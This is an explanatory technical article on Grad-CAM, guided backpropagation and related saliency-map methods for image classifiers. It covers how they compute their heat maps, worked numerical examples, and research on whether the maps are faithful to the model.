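# Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation: what these saliency maps show, and how they compare with Shapley-based attribution

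## What does a saliency map claim, and how could the claim be checked?

A saliency map scores each pixel or region of an image by its importance to a machine-learning model's output. Software usually draws the scores as a heat map on top of the image. If a neural network labels a photograph "dog", the map should show which parts led to that label. Attribution is the wider term for any method that assigns each input feature a share of the responsibility for an output, and saliency maps are attributions for images.

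Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, two of the best-known methods, each need only one backward pass through the network. People use Grad-CAM to get a coarse map of the regions that raised the score of a chosen class, and guided backpropagation to get a sharp picture of the details that the network responded to. Shapley-based attribution, which comes from game theory, is designed to divide the change in output among the parts of the image so that their shares add up to it exactly. This requires running the model many times on partly hidden images.

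Whether a saliency map is right depends on what "important" means, and the word has at least two reasonable readings. To tell them apart, the reader needs a rough idea of how the network computes its answer.

### How a classifier turns pixels into scores

Both gradient methods were designed for convolutional neural networks. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes a typical one with eight layers, which sorts colour images of 224 by 224 pixels into 1,000 classes. Its first layer slides 96 filters, each 7 by 7 pixels, across the image. Each filter produces a grid of numbers (activations), called a feature map, with high numbers where the image matches the filter's pattern. The network then applies the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, $\max(0, z)$, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Some layers also shrink the maps by keeping only the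 largest value in each small neighbourhood. Later layers process the feature maps below them in the same way, so their filters respond to larger and more complicated things. In this network, the second layer responded to corners and edges, the fourth to dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole objects such as keyboards, though one map in the fifth layer responded to grass in the background.

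The final feature maps have to become one score per class. Zeiler and Fergus used fully connected layers, where every unit takes a weighted sum of all the numbers below it. Many later networks use global average pooling. They average each final feature map into a single number, which records how strongly the feature occurred but not where, and then take a weighted sum of those averages for each class. Either way the result is a list of logits $S_c$, one raw score for each class $c$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

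$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

The probability of a class can rise because its own logit rises or because the other logits fall, so many attribution methods explain the logit rather than the probability.

Backpropagation computes gradients. It starts at the output and works back layer by layer with the chain rule, finding how much a tiny change in each number would change the result. At a ReLU, the gradient passes through unchanged if the ReLU's input was positive and becomes zero if it was negative. During training, engineers use the gradient of the error with respect to the filters and weights to adjust them and reduce the error. After training, they can hold the filters and weights fixed and carry the same calculation back to the pixels.

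### The plain gradient map and occlusion

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned that pixel gradient into a saliency map. They start from a linear model, $S_c(I) = w^\top I + b$, in which the size of a pixel's weight measures its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near a given image $I_0$, and the weights of that function are the derivatives $\partial S_c / \partial I$ at $I_0$. The map shows, at each pixel, the largest absolute derivative across the three colour channels. The brighter a pixel is, the more a small change to it can move the score.

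Simonyan and colleagues expected such pixels to lie on the object, and to some extent they do. They entered a 2013 competition for locating objects in photographs, using the maps as a starting point for cutting out the object, and got 46.4% of the images wrong. This was a respectable result for a network trained only on class labels. The winning system, which had learned from annotated positions, got 29.9% wrong.

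Zeiler and Fergus used a blunter technique, occlusion. They slid a grey square over the image, ran the classifier again at each position, and recorded the probability of the correct class. With a photograph of a Pomeranian and a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the network's answer became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the most active feature map in the fifth layer responded to text on the bodywork, but the classifier's output depended most on the wheel. A part of the image can therefore produce strong activation without having the most influence on the answer, which matters for any method that builds its map from activations.

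An occlusion score is easy to interpret because it is how much the output fell when that patch was covered. Computing it is slow, though, and Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, note that some methods of this type take hours for a single image. They also show that patch size affects the resulting map, and that the scores concentrate on the main subject only when the patches are large.

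### Two meanings of "important"

Gradients and occlusion measure different things, so they can rank the same inputs in opposite orders and both be correct. For example, the function $f(x_1, x_2) = 3x_1 + x_2$ has an output of 5 at the point $(0, 5)$. The gradient is $(3, 1)$, which ranks $x_1$ first because a small increase in $x_1$ would raise the output three times as much as the same increase in $x_2$. Occlusion with a baseline of zero for both inputs ranks $x_2$ first, because replacing $x_2$ with zero lowers the output by 5, while $x_1$ is already zero and contributes nothing.

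Ancona and colleagues illustrate the same point with an investment example. Suppose capital in ten years is $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, and an investor has put \$100,000 into the first asset and \$1,000 into the second. The gradient is larger for the second asset, so the next dollar would earn more there. But the first asset accounts for \$105,000 of the final \$115,000. They call the gradient a local attribution and the contribution relative to a baseline a global one, and they argue that people who ask for an explanation usually want the global one.

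A quick way to get from one to the other is to multiply each derivative by the value of its feature, $x_i \cdot \partial S_c / \partial x_i$. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes this product, gradient times input, as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. In the example above it gives $0 \times 3 = 0$ and $5 \times 1 = 5$, the same as occlusion, because the function is linear. For a deep network it is only an estimate. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) points out that if black has the value 0, the map will never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier recognises the ball correctly. Multiplying by the input can also carry a sharp edge from the photograph into the map where the gradient has none.

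The black ball disappears because the method treats black as "nothing there". Some baseline of this kind is unavoidable. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) observes that when people blame a cause, they compare what happened with what would have happened without it. The baseline represents the case without the cause. In the toy function, moving the baseline from $(0, 0)$ to $(2, 5)$ makes the contribution of $x_1$ equal to $-6$ and that of $x_2$ equal to 0. For photographs, the usual baselines are a black, blurred or average image, and none of them is obviously the correct picture of absence. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) concludes that every attribution method makes assumptions, and asks researchers to report the baseline and their other choices along with the heat map.

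### Saturation and noise

Even as a rough guide to contribution, the plain gradient has two well-known weaknesses. One is saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, and so is the gradient times the input. Both therefore attribute nothing to $x$, although raising it from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. Something similar can happen in a network when the input contains more than enough evidence for a class, so that a little more or less does not change the score. Shrikumar and colleagues found a practical case in a network trained to recognise DNA sequences that contain both of two short patterns. Gradient times input missed one of the patterns, while a method that compared each unit's activation with its value on a reference input found both.

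Occlusion handles the one-input example correctly, with $f(2) - f(0) = 1$. It fails on a similar function with two inputs, $f(x_1, x_2) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$ at $(1, 1)$. Either input alone is enough to bring the output to 1, so removing one changes nothing and both get a score of zero, even though removing both lowers the output to 0. Ancona and colleagues saw signs of this with an image of a handwritten zero. When they deleted pixels in order of their single-pixel occlusion scores, the network's output changed quickly at first, but after about 20 pixels the ranking from Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight path from the baseline to the image, did better. Shapley values handle redundancy by averaging over many combinations of hidden and visible parts, which is why they take so much computation.

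The other weakness of plain gradient maps is that they are grainy, with bright pixels scattered over both the object and the background. Smilkov and colleagues tracked the derivative for a single pixel while changing an image by an amount too small for a person to see. The derivative varied widely, although the network classified the image correctly throughout.

*The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) gives a mathematical reason why the gradient of a deep network, as a function of the input, starts to look like white noise, in which neighbouring values are unrelated. For a given input, each ReLU is either on or off, and the gradient is a sum over all the paths that run through units that are on, with each path contributing the product of its weights. Suppose that each input switches on half the units in each layer, and that two different inputs have a quarter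 of the units on in common. Then half the units that are on for the first input are also on for the second, so after $L$ layers the two inputs share only $1/2^L$ of their paths. The correlation between their gradients falls at the same rate, to about 0.001 after ten layers. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, slow this decline a great deal. With them and the usual normalisation, the correlation falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{L}$.

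This is more suggestive than conclusive for saliency maps. The theorem covers networks with random weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect the effect to weaken during training. The theorem also concerns gradients at different inputs, not neighbouring pixels in one map. It does help explain how two nearly identical photographs could produce quite different maps.

*Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the grain in a saliency map carries information. A network was trained on small photographs after the top left corner of each had been replaced with random pixels. The corner carried no information about the class, and accuracy hardly changed, but the gradient there was still not zero. The paper concludes that the maps can be untruthful, which seems slightly too strong. The experiment shows that the corner was useless for the task, but a trained network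 may still react a little to useless pixels. The map could therefore be correct about the network's sensitivity, though it is misleading if read as a list of reasons for the label.

Later work supports the view that at least some of the grain is real. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) trained otherwise identical networks with smoothed versions of the ReLU and found that smoother versions gave less grainy gradient maps. They trace the grain to the network's own reliance on fine detail, so a method that smooths the map afterwards describes a somewhat different, smoother network. They count Grad-CAM as such a method. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) proves that differentiation also exaggerates fine detail. The derivative of $\sin(kx)$ is $k\cos(kx)$, so a pattern that repeats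 ten times as fast gets ten times the weight, and a faint dependence on texture can dominate the map.

### Faithful, plausible, well localised

The argument over noise depends on the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility, which *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) draws for language models and which applies equally to images. Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model computed, while plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. For example, a second system trained on explanations that people wrote will produce sensible reasons for the model's decisions, but those reasons have no guaranteed connection to the decisions.

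A third property, localisation, is how well the map covers the object an annotator marked. It is the easiest of the three to measure. One common metric checks whether the brightest pixel falls inside the marked region, and another gives the fraction of the map's total score that lies inside it. Researchers often use localisation as a proxy for one of the other two properties. For example, *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a framework for assessing medical heat maps, defines plausibility as agreement with human explanations and measures it by overlap with a lesion outlined by a person.

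Overlap is a reasonable measure of agreement with a radiologist but a poor measure of faithfulness, because a model may use something other than the object. If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful map would highlight the water and score badly on localisation, and most viewers would think it was broken. A rectangle drawn by hand around the boat would score perfectly but give no information about the classifier. The same problem occurs in real data. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) discusses a widely used collection of brain scans in which a model can predict the type of tumour from information outside the tumour. For this reason, *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026), which proposes a new method related to Grad-CAM, reports both localisation and faithfulness scores and treats them as complementary. The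 competition result of Simonyan and colleagues shows that gradient maps help to find objects, but it doesn't establish whether the network relied on the pixels they marked.

Picking the map that looks most sensible is no better. Ancona and colleagues warn that people favour explanations close to what they expect over those from methods that may follow the network more closely.

A test of faithfulness has to involve the model. The most common approach is to remove pixels in order of their score and measure how fast the output falls, or to restore them in that order and measure how fast it recovers. Sundararajan and colleagues object that an image with missing pixels is unlike the images the network was trained on, so the output may fall for that reason alone. The available measures also disagree with each other. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, by Kowsar, Rezaei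 and colleagues, compared eleven methods on three networks and found that those with good faithfulness scores were often unstable under small changes to the image. Experimenters can avoid part of this difficulty by building a model in which some region of the image cannot affect the output. Any importance that a map assigns to that region is then an error.

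## How does Grad-CAM compute its heat map?

Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, extends an earlier method called class activation mapping (CAM). *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced CAM for networks with global average pooling just before the last layer. In such a network the logit is already a sum over positions in the image, so computing the heat map takes almost no extra work.

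### From CAM to Grad-CAM

Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the activation of feature map $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, $Z$ the number of positions in the map, and $w_k^c$ the weight that connects the average of feature map $k$ to class $c$. Leaving out a constant, the logit is

$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \, \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\Big(\sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

The two forms differ only in the order of addition. The bracket on the right is the CAM value at position $(i,j)$, and the average of these values over all positions is the logit. Each class has its own weights, so the map is class-discriminative, meaning it changes with the class being explained. For one photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" covered the rounded upper part and the map for "palace" covered the flat lower part.

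This method did not work directly on many networks of the time, such as VGG and AlexNet, because they had several fully connected layers after the last convolutional layer and so had no single weight $w_k^c$ for each feature map and class. Zhou and colleagues replaced those layers with a new convolutional layer and global average pooling, then trained the network further on 1.3 million images. Accuracy usually fell by one or two percentage points, but AlexNet's error rose from 42.6% to 51.1% until they added two more convolutional layers. The resulting map explains the rebuilt network, not the original one.

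Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, avoided the rebuilding by putting a gradient in place of the learned weight:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The software first runs the image through the network and stores the feature maps of one convolutional layer. It then backpropagates from the logit of the chosen class to that layer, which gives a gradient for every cell of every feature map. It averages the gradients over each feature map's cells to get its channel weight $\alpha_k^c$, which measures how strongly the logit responds to that feature map as a whole. Finally, it multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results cell by cell, and sets negative totals to zero.

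A small example shows how this relates to CAM. Suppose a network with global average pooling has two final feature maps, and the class weights are 2 and $-1$:

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each feature map has an average of 1, so the logit is $2 \times 1 - 1 \times 1 = 1$. Raising any cell of $A^1$ by a small amount raises the average by a quarter of that amount and the logit by half of it. The gradient is therefore 0.5 in every cell of $A^1$ and, by the same reasoning, $-0.25$ in every cell of $A^2$. These are the channel weights, and the map before the ReLU is

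$$0.5\,A^1 - 0.25\,A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Before the ReLU, the map's cells sum to 1, which is the logit. CAM would give the same map multiplied by four, but this difference disappears when the software rescales the map for display. The ReLU then replaces the $-1$ with zero, so the cells sum to 2 rather than to the logit. A viewer can see that the top left supported the class, but not that the bottom right counted against it.

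Selvaraju and colleagues justify the ReLU by saying that negative areas are likely to belong to other classes. In their tests, leaving it out raised the top-1 localisation error on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, from 59.65% to 74.98%. This is a good reason to use the ReLU for finding objects, but a weaker reason to use it for explaining the score, because evidence against a class also affects the score. To recover the discarded evidence, they reverse the sign of the gradients before the final step, which produces a map of the regions that count against the class. In the example, that would be the bottom right.

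Localisation error can be a misleading way to choose between versions of a method. In the same table, taking the absolute value of every gradient lowered the error slightly, to 58.19%, even though this treats evidence for and against the class alike. Selvaraju and colleagues point out that most ImageNet photographs contain objects of only one class, so the benchmark hardly penalises a map that fails to distinguish between classes.

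When fully connected layers follow the feature maps, the gradient usually differs from cell to cell, and the channel weight is only an average. The map is then an approximation. Its cells need not sum to the logit, and it can highlight regions that did not raise the score. The exact case has become more common. Cai (2025) notes in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* that global average pooling is now standard in widely used families of networks, including ResNet, EfficientNet and the Swin Transformer. On these networks, Grad-CAM is CAM followed by a ReLU if it uses the feature maps that go directly into the pooling.

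Grad-CAM can also start from any output that has a gradient, such as a word in a caption. Selvaraju and colleagues applied it to a network that answers questions about photographs. For a question about the colour of a red fire hydrant with a yellow top, the map for the answer "red" covered the lower part of the hydrant and the map for "yellow" covered the top.

### The grid and the choice of layer

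Grad-CAM's map has the same height and width as the feature maps it uses. For the last convolutional layer of VGG this is 14 by 14, so on an image of 224 by 224 pixels each cell corresponds to a block of 16 by 16 pixels. Bilinear interpolation then enlarges the map to the size of the image, filling in the pixels between cell centres with weighted averages of the nearest cells. The smooth edges of a Grad-CAM picture come from this step and do not show where an object's outline lies. Each activation also depends on an area of the image much larger than its own block, so the method is less precise than even the 14 by 14 grid suggests.

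A coarse grid can miss things. Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM maps as a starting point for outlining objects and found that thin bicycles disappeared, possibly because the grid was too coarse. Zhou and colleagues saw a similar effect with CAM when they removed some of the later layers of a network called GoogLeNet. The grid grew from 7 by 7 to 14 by 14, and top-1 localisation error fell from 60.09% to 56.40%, even though the network had become slightly worse at classification.

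Grad-CAM usually uses the last convolutional layer as a compromise. An earlier layer would give a finer grid, but its features are more local and less closely tied to a class. The fully connected layers that follow no longer preserve position. When Selvaraju and colleagues moved back through the layers of VGG-16 and AlexNet, the maps for "tiger cat" covered the cat less and less well.

"The last convolutional layer" can still be ambiguous. Cai notes that a normalisation step and a ReLU usually come between that layer and the pooling, so the feature maps differ before and after these steps. The choice of layer matters a great deal for Swin Transformers. Grad-CAM and most related methods did no better on Cai's main measures than a method with random channel weights when they used features from the first normalisation layer of the final block.

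### Logit or probability

The formulas above use the logit, as the original method does. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, found that some Grad-CAM software uses the probability instead. The resulting map can be quite different. A feature that raises every logit by the same amount doesn't change the probabilities, so it can be bright in a logit map but absent from a probability map.

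Cai worked out the exact relation. Let $E_c$ be the logit map for class $c$ before the ReLU, and $P_k$ the probability of class $k$. The chain rule gives $\partial P_c / \partial S_c = P_c(1 - P_c)$ for the class itself and $\partial P_c / \partial S_k = -P_c P_k$ for each other class. Averaging gradients and multiplying by feature maps are both linear operations, so the same factors carry over to the maps:

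$$E_c^{\text{prob}} = P_c \sum_{k \neq c} P_k \,(E_c - E_k)$$

The probability map therefore subtracts the maps of the other classes from the map of the chosen class, giving the most weight to the most likely of those other classes.

To see the effect, add a second class to the earlier example, with weights 2 and $-2$. Its logit is 0 and its map is $\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & -2 \end{pmatrix}$. The first class has a probability of about 0.73 and the second about 0.27, so the probability map for the first class is

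$$0.73 \times 0.27 \times \left[\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & -2 \end{pmatrix}\right] \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

After the ReLU, the logit map shows only the top left and the probability map shows only the bottom right. Both maps are correct. The top-left feature raises both logits by 2, so it is evidence for the first class but doesn't favor it over the second. The bottom-right feature lowers the first logit by 1 and the second by 2, which raises the first class's probability. Without this feature, each class would have a probability of 0.5.

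Lerma and Lucas use this kind of case to argue against using logits. Suppose another network had the same feature maps, but the second weight for each class was 3 higher. The two networks would give the same probabilities for every image, yet the second network's logit map for the first class would be equally bright in the top left and the bottom right. Training with the usual loss depends only on the probabilities, so it can't determine which of the two maps is right.

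The argument is strong if the question is why the network preferred one class to another. In Cai's example, a photograph of a cat and a dog, ResNet-18's logit map for "tiger cat" also highlighted the dog, while the probability map did not.

The probability version works poorly when the network is nearly certain, because every $P_k$ in the formula is then close to zero and the whole map shrinks towards zero. Cai shows this with a picture of an axolotl, a kind of salamander, which ResNet-18 recognised with a probability above $1 - 10^{-15}$. The logit map highlighted the animal, but the probability map did not. In exact arithmetic, rescaling the map for display would undo most of the shrinkage, but rounding errors probably dominate with numbers this small. Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities, but they suggest logits for Grad-CAM because of this problem.

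Cai's solution is to explain the sum of the logit and the logarithm of the probability, which works well on both photographs. In the two-class example, however, the bottom-right cell would still be about $-0.73$, so the ReLU would hide the only feature that separated the classes.

The choice also affects how to interpret a convincing map. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a cat and a dog very slightly, so that VGG-16 classified it as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "tiger cat" fell to about $10^{-16}$, but the Grad-CAM maps for the cat and the dog still highlighted the right animals. They describe this as robustness. It also means that a logit map can accurately highlight a cat when the network assigns that class almost no probability, and that such a map doesn't explain why the network classified the image as an airliner.

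### The original evidence

Selvaraju and colleagues tested Grad-CAM in several ways, and the results helped make it popular. The first test was object localisation on ImageNet. They kept the cells above 15% of the map's maximum, drew a box around the largest connected area, and compared it with the box annotators had drawn. With VGG-16, Grad-CAM had a top-1 localisation error of 56.51%, against 57.20% for CAM and 61.12% for the plain gradient method of Simonyan and colleagues.

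Grad-CAM's small advantage over CAM probably isn't evidence of better maps. A top-1 answer counts as correct only if both the class and the box are right, and the network rebuilt for CAM was a worse classifier, with an error of 33.40% against 30.38% for the original network. Among the images that each network classified correctly, CAM's box was right about 64% of the time and Grad-CAM's about 62%. CAM also did better when each method had five guesses, with an error of 45.14% against Grad-CAM's 46.41%. Grad-CAM's main benefit was that it located objects about as well as CAM without any change to the network.

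The second test was a version of the pointing game, which checks whether the brightest point of a map falls on the named object. It compared Grad-CAM with c-MWP, a method that passes a probability backwards through the network instead of a gradient. Selvaraju and colleagues changed the rules so that each method made maps for the network's five most likely classes and could reject a class if its map was too faint. Rejecting a class that was absent from the picture counted as a success, so the score measures both how well a method locates objects and how well it rejects absent ones. Grad-CAM scored 70.58% and c-MWP 60.30%.

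Only the third test measured faithfulness. Selvaraju and colleagues compared each method's ranking of image patches with the ranking from occlusion on 2,510 photographs. The average rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. They conclude that Grad-CAM is more faithful to the model than all existing methods.

A correlation of 0.25 means that Grad-CAM agreed only weakly with occlusion, on a scale from $-1$ to 1 where 0 means the rankings are unrelated. The agreement was still better than chance, and better than guided backpropagation's. If the figure is Spearman's coefficient, the most common kind, and the scores roughly follow a bell curve, Grad-CAM and occlusion would put two randomly chosen patches in the same order about 59% of the time, compared with about 56% for guided backpropagation and 50% for a random map. Agreement of 59% is far too low for a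 user to treat a Grad-CAM map as a faster substitute for occlusion on a particular image.

The low figure also doesn't prove that Grad-CAM was wrong in the remaining cases. Occlusion has faults too, because its results depend on patch size and it fails when either of two features would be enough for the prediction. For their illustrations, Selvaraju and colleagues tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and preferred 35 based on appearance, as a compromise between sharpness and smoothness. CAM's correlation was 0.208, although CAM and Grad-CAM give essentially the same map wherever both apply. The gap between their correlations probably reflects the different network more than the method, and it is about half as large as the gap between Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation.

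### Guided Grad-CAM and later variants

A Grad-CAM map can show that the network's evidence for "tiger cat" lies on the cat, but not whether it lies in the stripes or the ears. Guided Grad-CAM is meant to add this detail. Selvaraju and colleagues enlarge the Grad-CAM map to the size of the image and multiply it, pixel by pixel, by a guided backpropagation map. The result is dark wherever either map is zero. In their example, the cat's stripes, ears and eyes stand out and the dog beside it disappears. The guided backpropagation maps for the cat and the dog were nearly identical, so it was almost entirely Grad-CAM that singled out the cat. Guided Grad-CAM's correlation with occlusion was 0.261, hardly higher than Grad-CAM's, so by that measure the sharper map was not much more faithful.

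Grad-CAM++ computes each channel weight as a weighted average of only the positive gradients, to cover several objects of the same class. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, found errors in its derivation and showed that the weights in this average are nearly always close to one half, so they have little effect. They dimmed each photograph according to its heat map, ran the network again and compared the probabilities of the correct class. On 4,219 images, Grad-CAM++ gave probabilities 24% higher than Grad-CAM on average, but only 6% higher than a version of Grad-CAM that dropped the negative gradients. With maps based on probabilities, the 6% difference fell to 1%.

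*Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) weights the feature maps without using gradients. It enlarges each feature map, uses it as a mask on the photograph, and runs the network on the masked picture. The score for the chosen class determines that map's weight. Wang and colleagues took this approach because Grad-CAM's weights can be misleading. In one example with three feature maps, the map with the largest Grad-CAM weight covered an animal's head, but it raised the score the least when only its region was visible.

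On 2,000 ImageNet photographs, Wang and colleagues kept the half of each image that the map ranked highest and measured how much the network's confidence dropped. The average drop was 31.5% for Score-CAM and 47.8% for Grad-CAM. The test probably favors Score-CAM, because it resembles the procedure that sets Score-CAM's weights. Score-CAM is slow because it needs a separate run for every feature map. Cai reports that it took more than 32 hours to process 50,000 images with ResNet-50, while Grad-CAM took 30 minutes.

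## Can Grad-CAM highlight regions that the model did not use?

Yes, because Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight, the average gradient over its cells, and applies that weight at every position. Later layers may use a feature at the top of the image but not at the bottom, and Grad-CAM can still highlight it in both places.

Suppose that a network's last convolutional layer produces one feature map $A$, and that a single linear layer turns it into the logit. Let $G$ hold the gradient of the logit for each cell:

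$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The top-left and bottom-right corners of the feature map $A$ both have activation 2, but their weights are 4 and 0, so the logit is $4 \times 2 + 0 \times 2 = 8$ and comes entirely from the top-left corner. Grad-CAM multiplies $A$ by the average of the four gradients. In a linear layer the gradients are the weights, which average 1 here, so Grad-CAM's map is $A$ itself, with both corners equally bright. Yet erasing the feature in the bottom right would leave the logit at 8.

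If the gradients are instead $\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$, the logit is $6 - 2 = 4$, and it would rise to 6 without the bottom-right corner. The average gradient is 0.5, which gives the map $\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$. After rescaling for display, this map looks the same as the first, although the bottom-right corner now lowers the logit.

Averaging the gradients can also hide a region that mattered. With gradients $\begin{pmatrix} 4 & -6 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$, the top-left corner again supplies the whole logit of 8. The top-right cell contributes nothing because its activation is zero, but its gradient lowers the average to $-0.5$. Every active cell then gets a negative score, which the final ReLU sets to zero, so the map is blank.

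### HiResCAM

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified this fault and proposed a variant without the averaging. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient and then adds up the feature maps:

$$H^c = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k} \odot A^k$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication cell by cell, so this is gradient times input, applied to feature maps instead of pixels. For the first two examples it gives

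$$\begin{pmatrix} 8 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 0 \\ 0 & -2 \end{pmatrix}$$

In both cases the cells sum to the logit. The usual ReLU would still set the $-2$ to zero but would no longer leave a bright spot there.

Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM is exact for any convolutional network that ends in one fully connected layer. In such a network, every cell of every feature map has its own weight for each class:

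$$S_c = b_c + \sum_{i,j} \sum_k w^{c,k}_{ij} A^k_{ij}$$

The derivative of $S_c$ with respect to $A^k_{ij}$ is $w^{c,k}_{ij}$, so HiResCAM's value at position $(i,j)$ is the inner sum, which is that position's term in the logit. Setting all the activations at that position to zero would lower the logit by exactly this amount. Grad-CAM replaces each $w^{c,k}_{ij}$ with its average over all positions, and the network never computes the products of these averages and the activations.

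Global average pooling removes the problem at the last convolutional layer, because it gives every cell of a feature map the same gradient. Draelos and Carin show that in networks such as ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet, HiResCAM produces the same map there as CAM and Grad-CAM, up to a constant factor. This isn't guaranteed at earlier layers, where gradients usually differ from cell to cell.

For networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG, neither Grad-CAM nor HiResCAM is guaranteed to highlight only regions the model used. HiResCAM still avoids averaging the gradients, but they can be near zero where the network's response has saturated. *Explainable multiple abnormality classification of chest CT volumes* (2021) discusses earlier medical imaging studies and flags several whose Grad-CAM maps may mislead because the network ended in more than one fully connected layer or because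 the researchers used other layers.

To see how much the averaging matters in practice, Draelos and Carin trained variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 on PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection of photographs with outlines of 20 kinds of object. They replaced the global average pooling with one fully connected layer over all positions, so that the two methods would differ, and measured the distance between each map and the true contributions of the cells. HiResCAM's distance was zero for every class, as it must be, since the proof shows that its map is identical to the true contributions. Grad-CAM's average distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes, so the averaging changed the maps for all 20 classes.

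Grad-CAM nevertheless covered the labelled objects slightly better. On the ResNet variant, its average overlap with the objects' outlines was 31.8%, against 29.1% for HiResCAM. On the DenseNet variant, the figures were 29.4% and 28.9%. Crowd workers compared 250 pairs of maps without knowing which method had made each map. For most classes, they more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. For sofas, they judged Grad-CAM more focused in 80% of comparisons and HiResCAM in 13%.

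Draelos and Carin suggest that averaging puts too much weight on a few strong feature maps, which often happen to cover more of the object. A person choosing by eye would therefore often pick the less faithful map. In one of their examples, Grad-CAM highlighted only a potted plant, while HiResCAM showed that the network also used other parts of the picture. The error can also make a sensible model look wrong. For two lung abnormalities in chest CT scans, HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, but Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall.

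### Tests with regions that cannot affect the output

A stricter test uses a network in which part of the image cannot affect the output. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, arranged four photographs in a two-by-two grid and gave each its own classification head. The top-left and bottom-right photographs belonged to the same class, but only the top-left one could affect the score being explained. Grad-CAM highlighted both. Layer-CAM, which doesn't average gradients over positions, highlighted almost only the top-left one. The networks were VGG11 and ResNet18, and *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) found the same pattern with VGG19 and ResNet152.

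The ResNet results don't contradict the proof for global average pooling, because the experiment replaced that pooling with separate pooling for each photograph. The gradient was therefore zero in three quarters of the grid and non-zero in the rest, and averaging the gradient fails in this situation. An ordinary ResNet wouldn't have this problem at its last layer.

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, combine a theorem with an experiment on a trained network. The theorem concerns a small network with one convolutional layer of $V$ filters, a ReLU, max pooling and one linear layer. They set the linear layer's weights for the lower half of the feature maps to zero, so that this half can't affect the output. They draw the filters and the remaining weights at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\tau$. If $V$ is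 greater than 20, the expected Grad-CAM score at any position satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_{ij}\big] \;\geq\; \frac{V-20}{\sqrt{V}} \, \sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}} \; \frac{\tau^2}{hw} \, \lVert m_{ij} \rVert_2$$

Here $m_{ij}$ is the patch of the image under the filter at that position, $h \times w$ is the size of the feature maps, and $h' \times w'$ is their size after pooling. The right-hand side is positive wherever the patch isn't completely black, and it doesn't depend on whether the position is in the connected or disconnected half.

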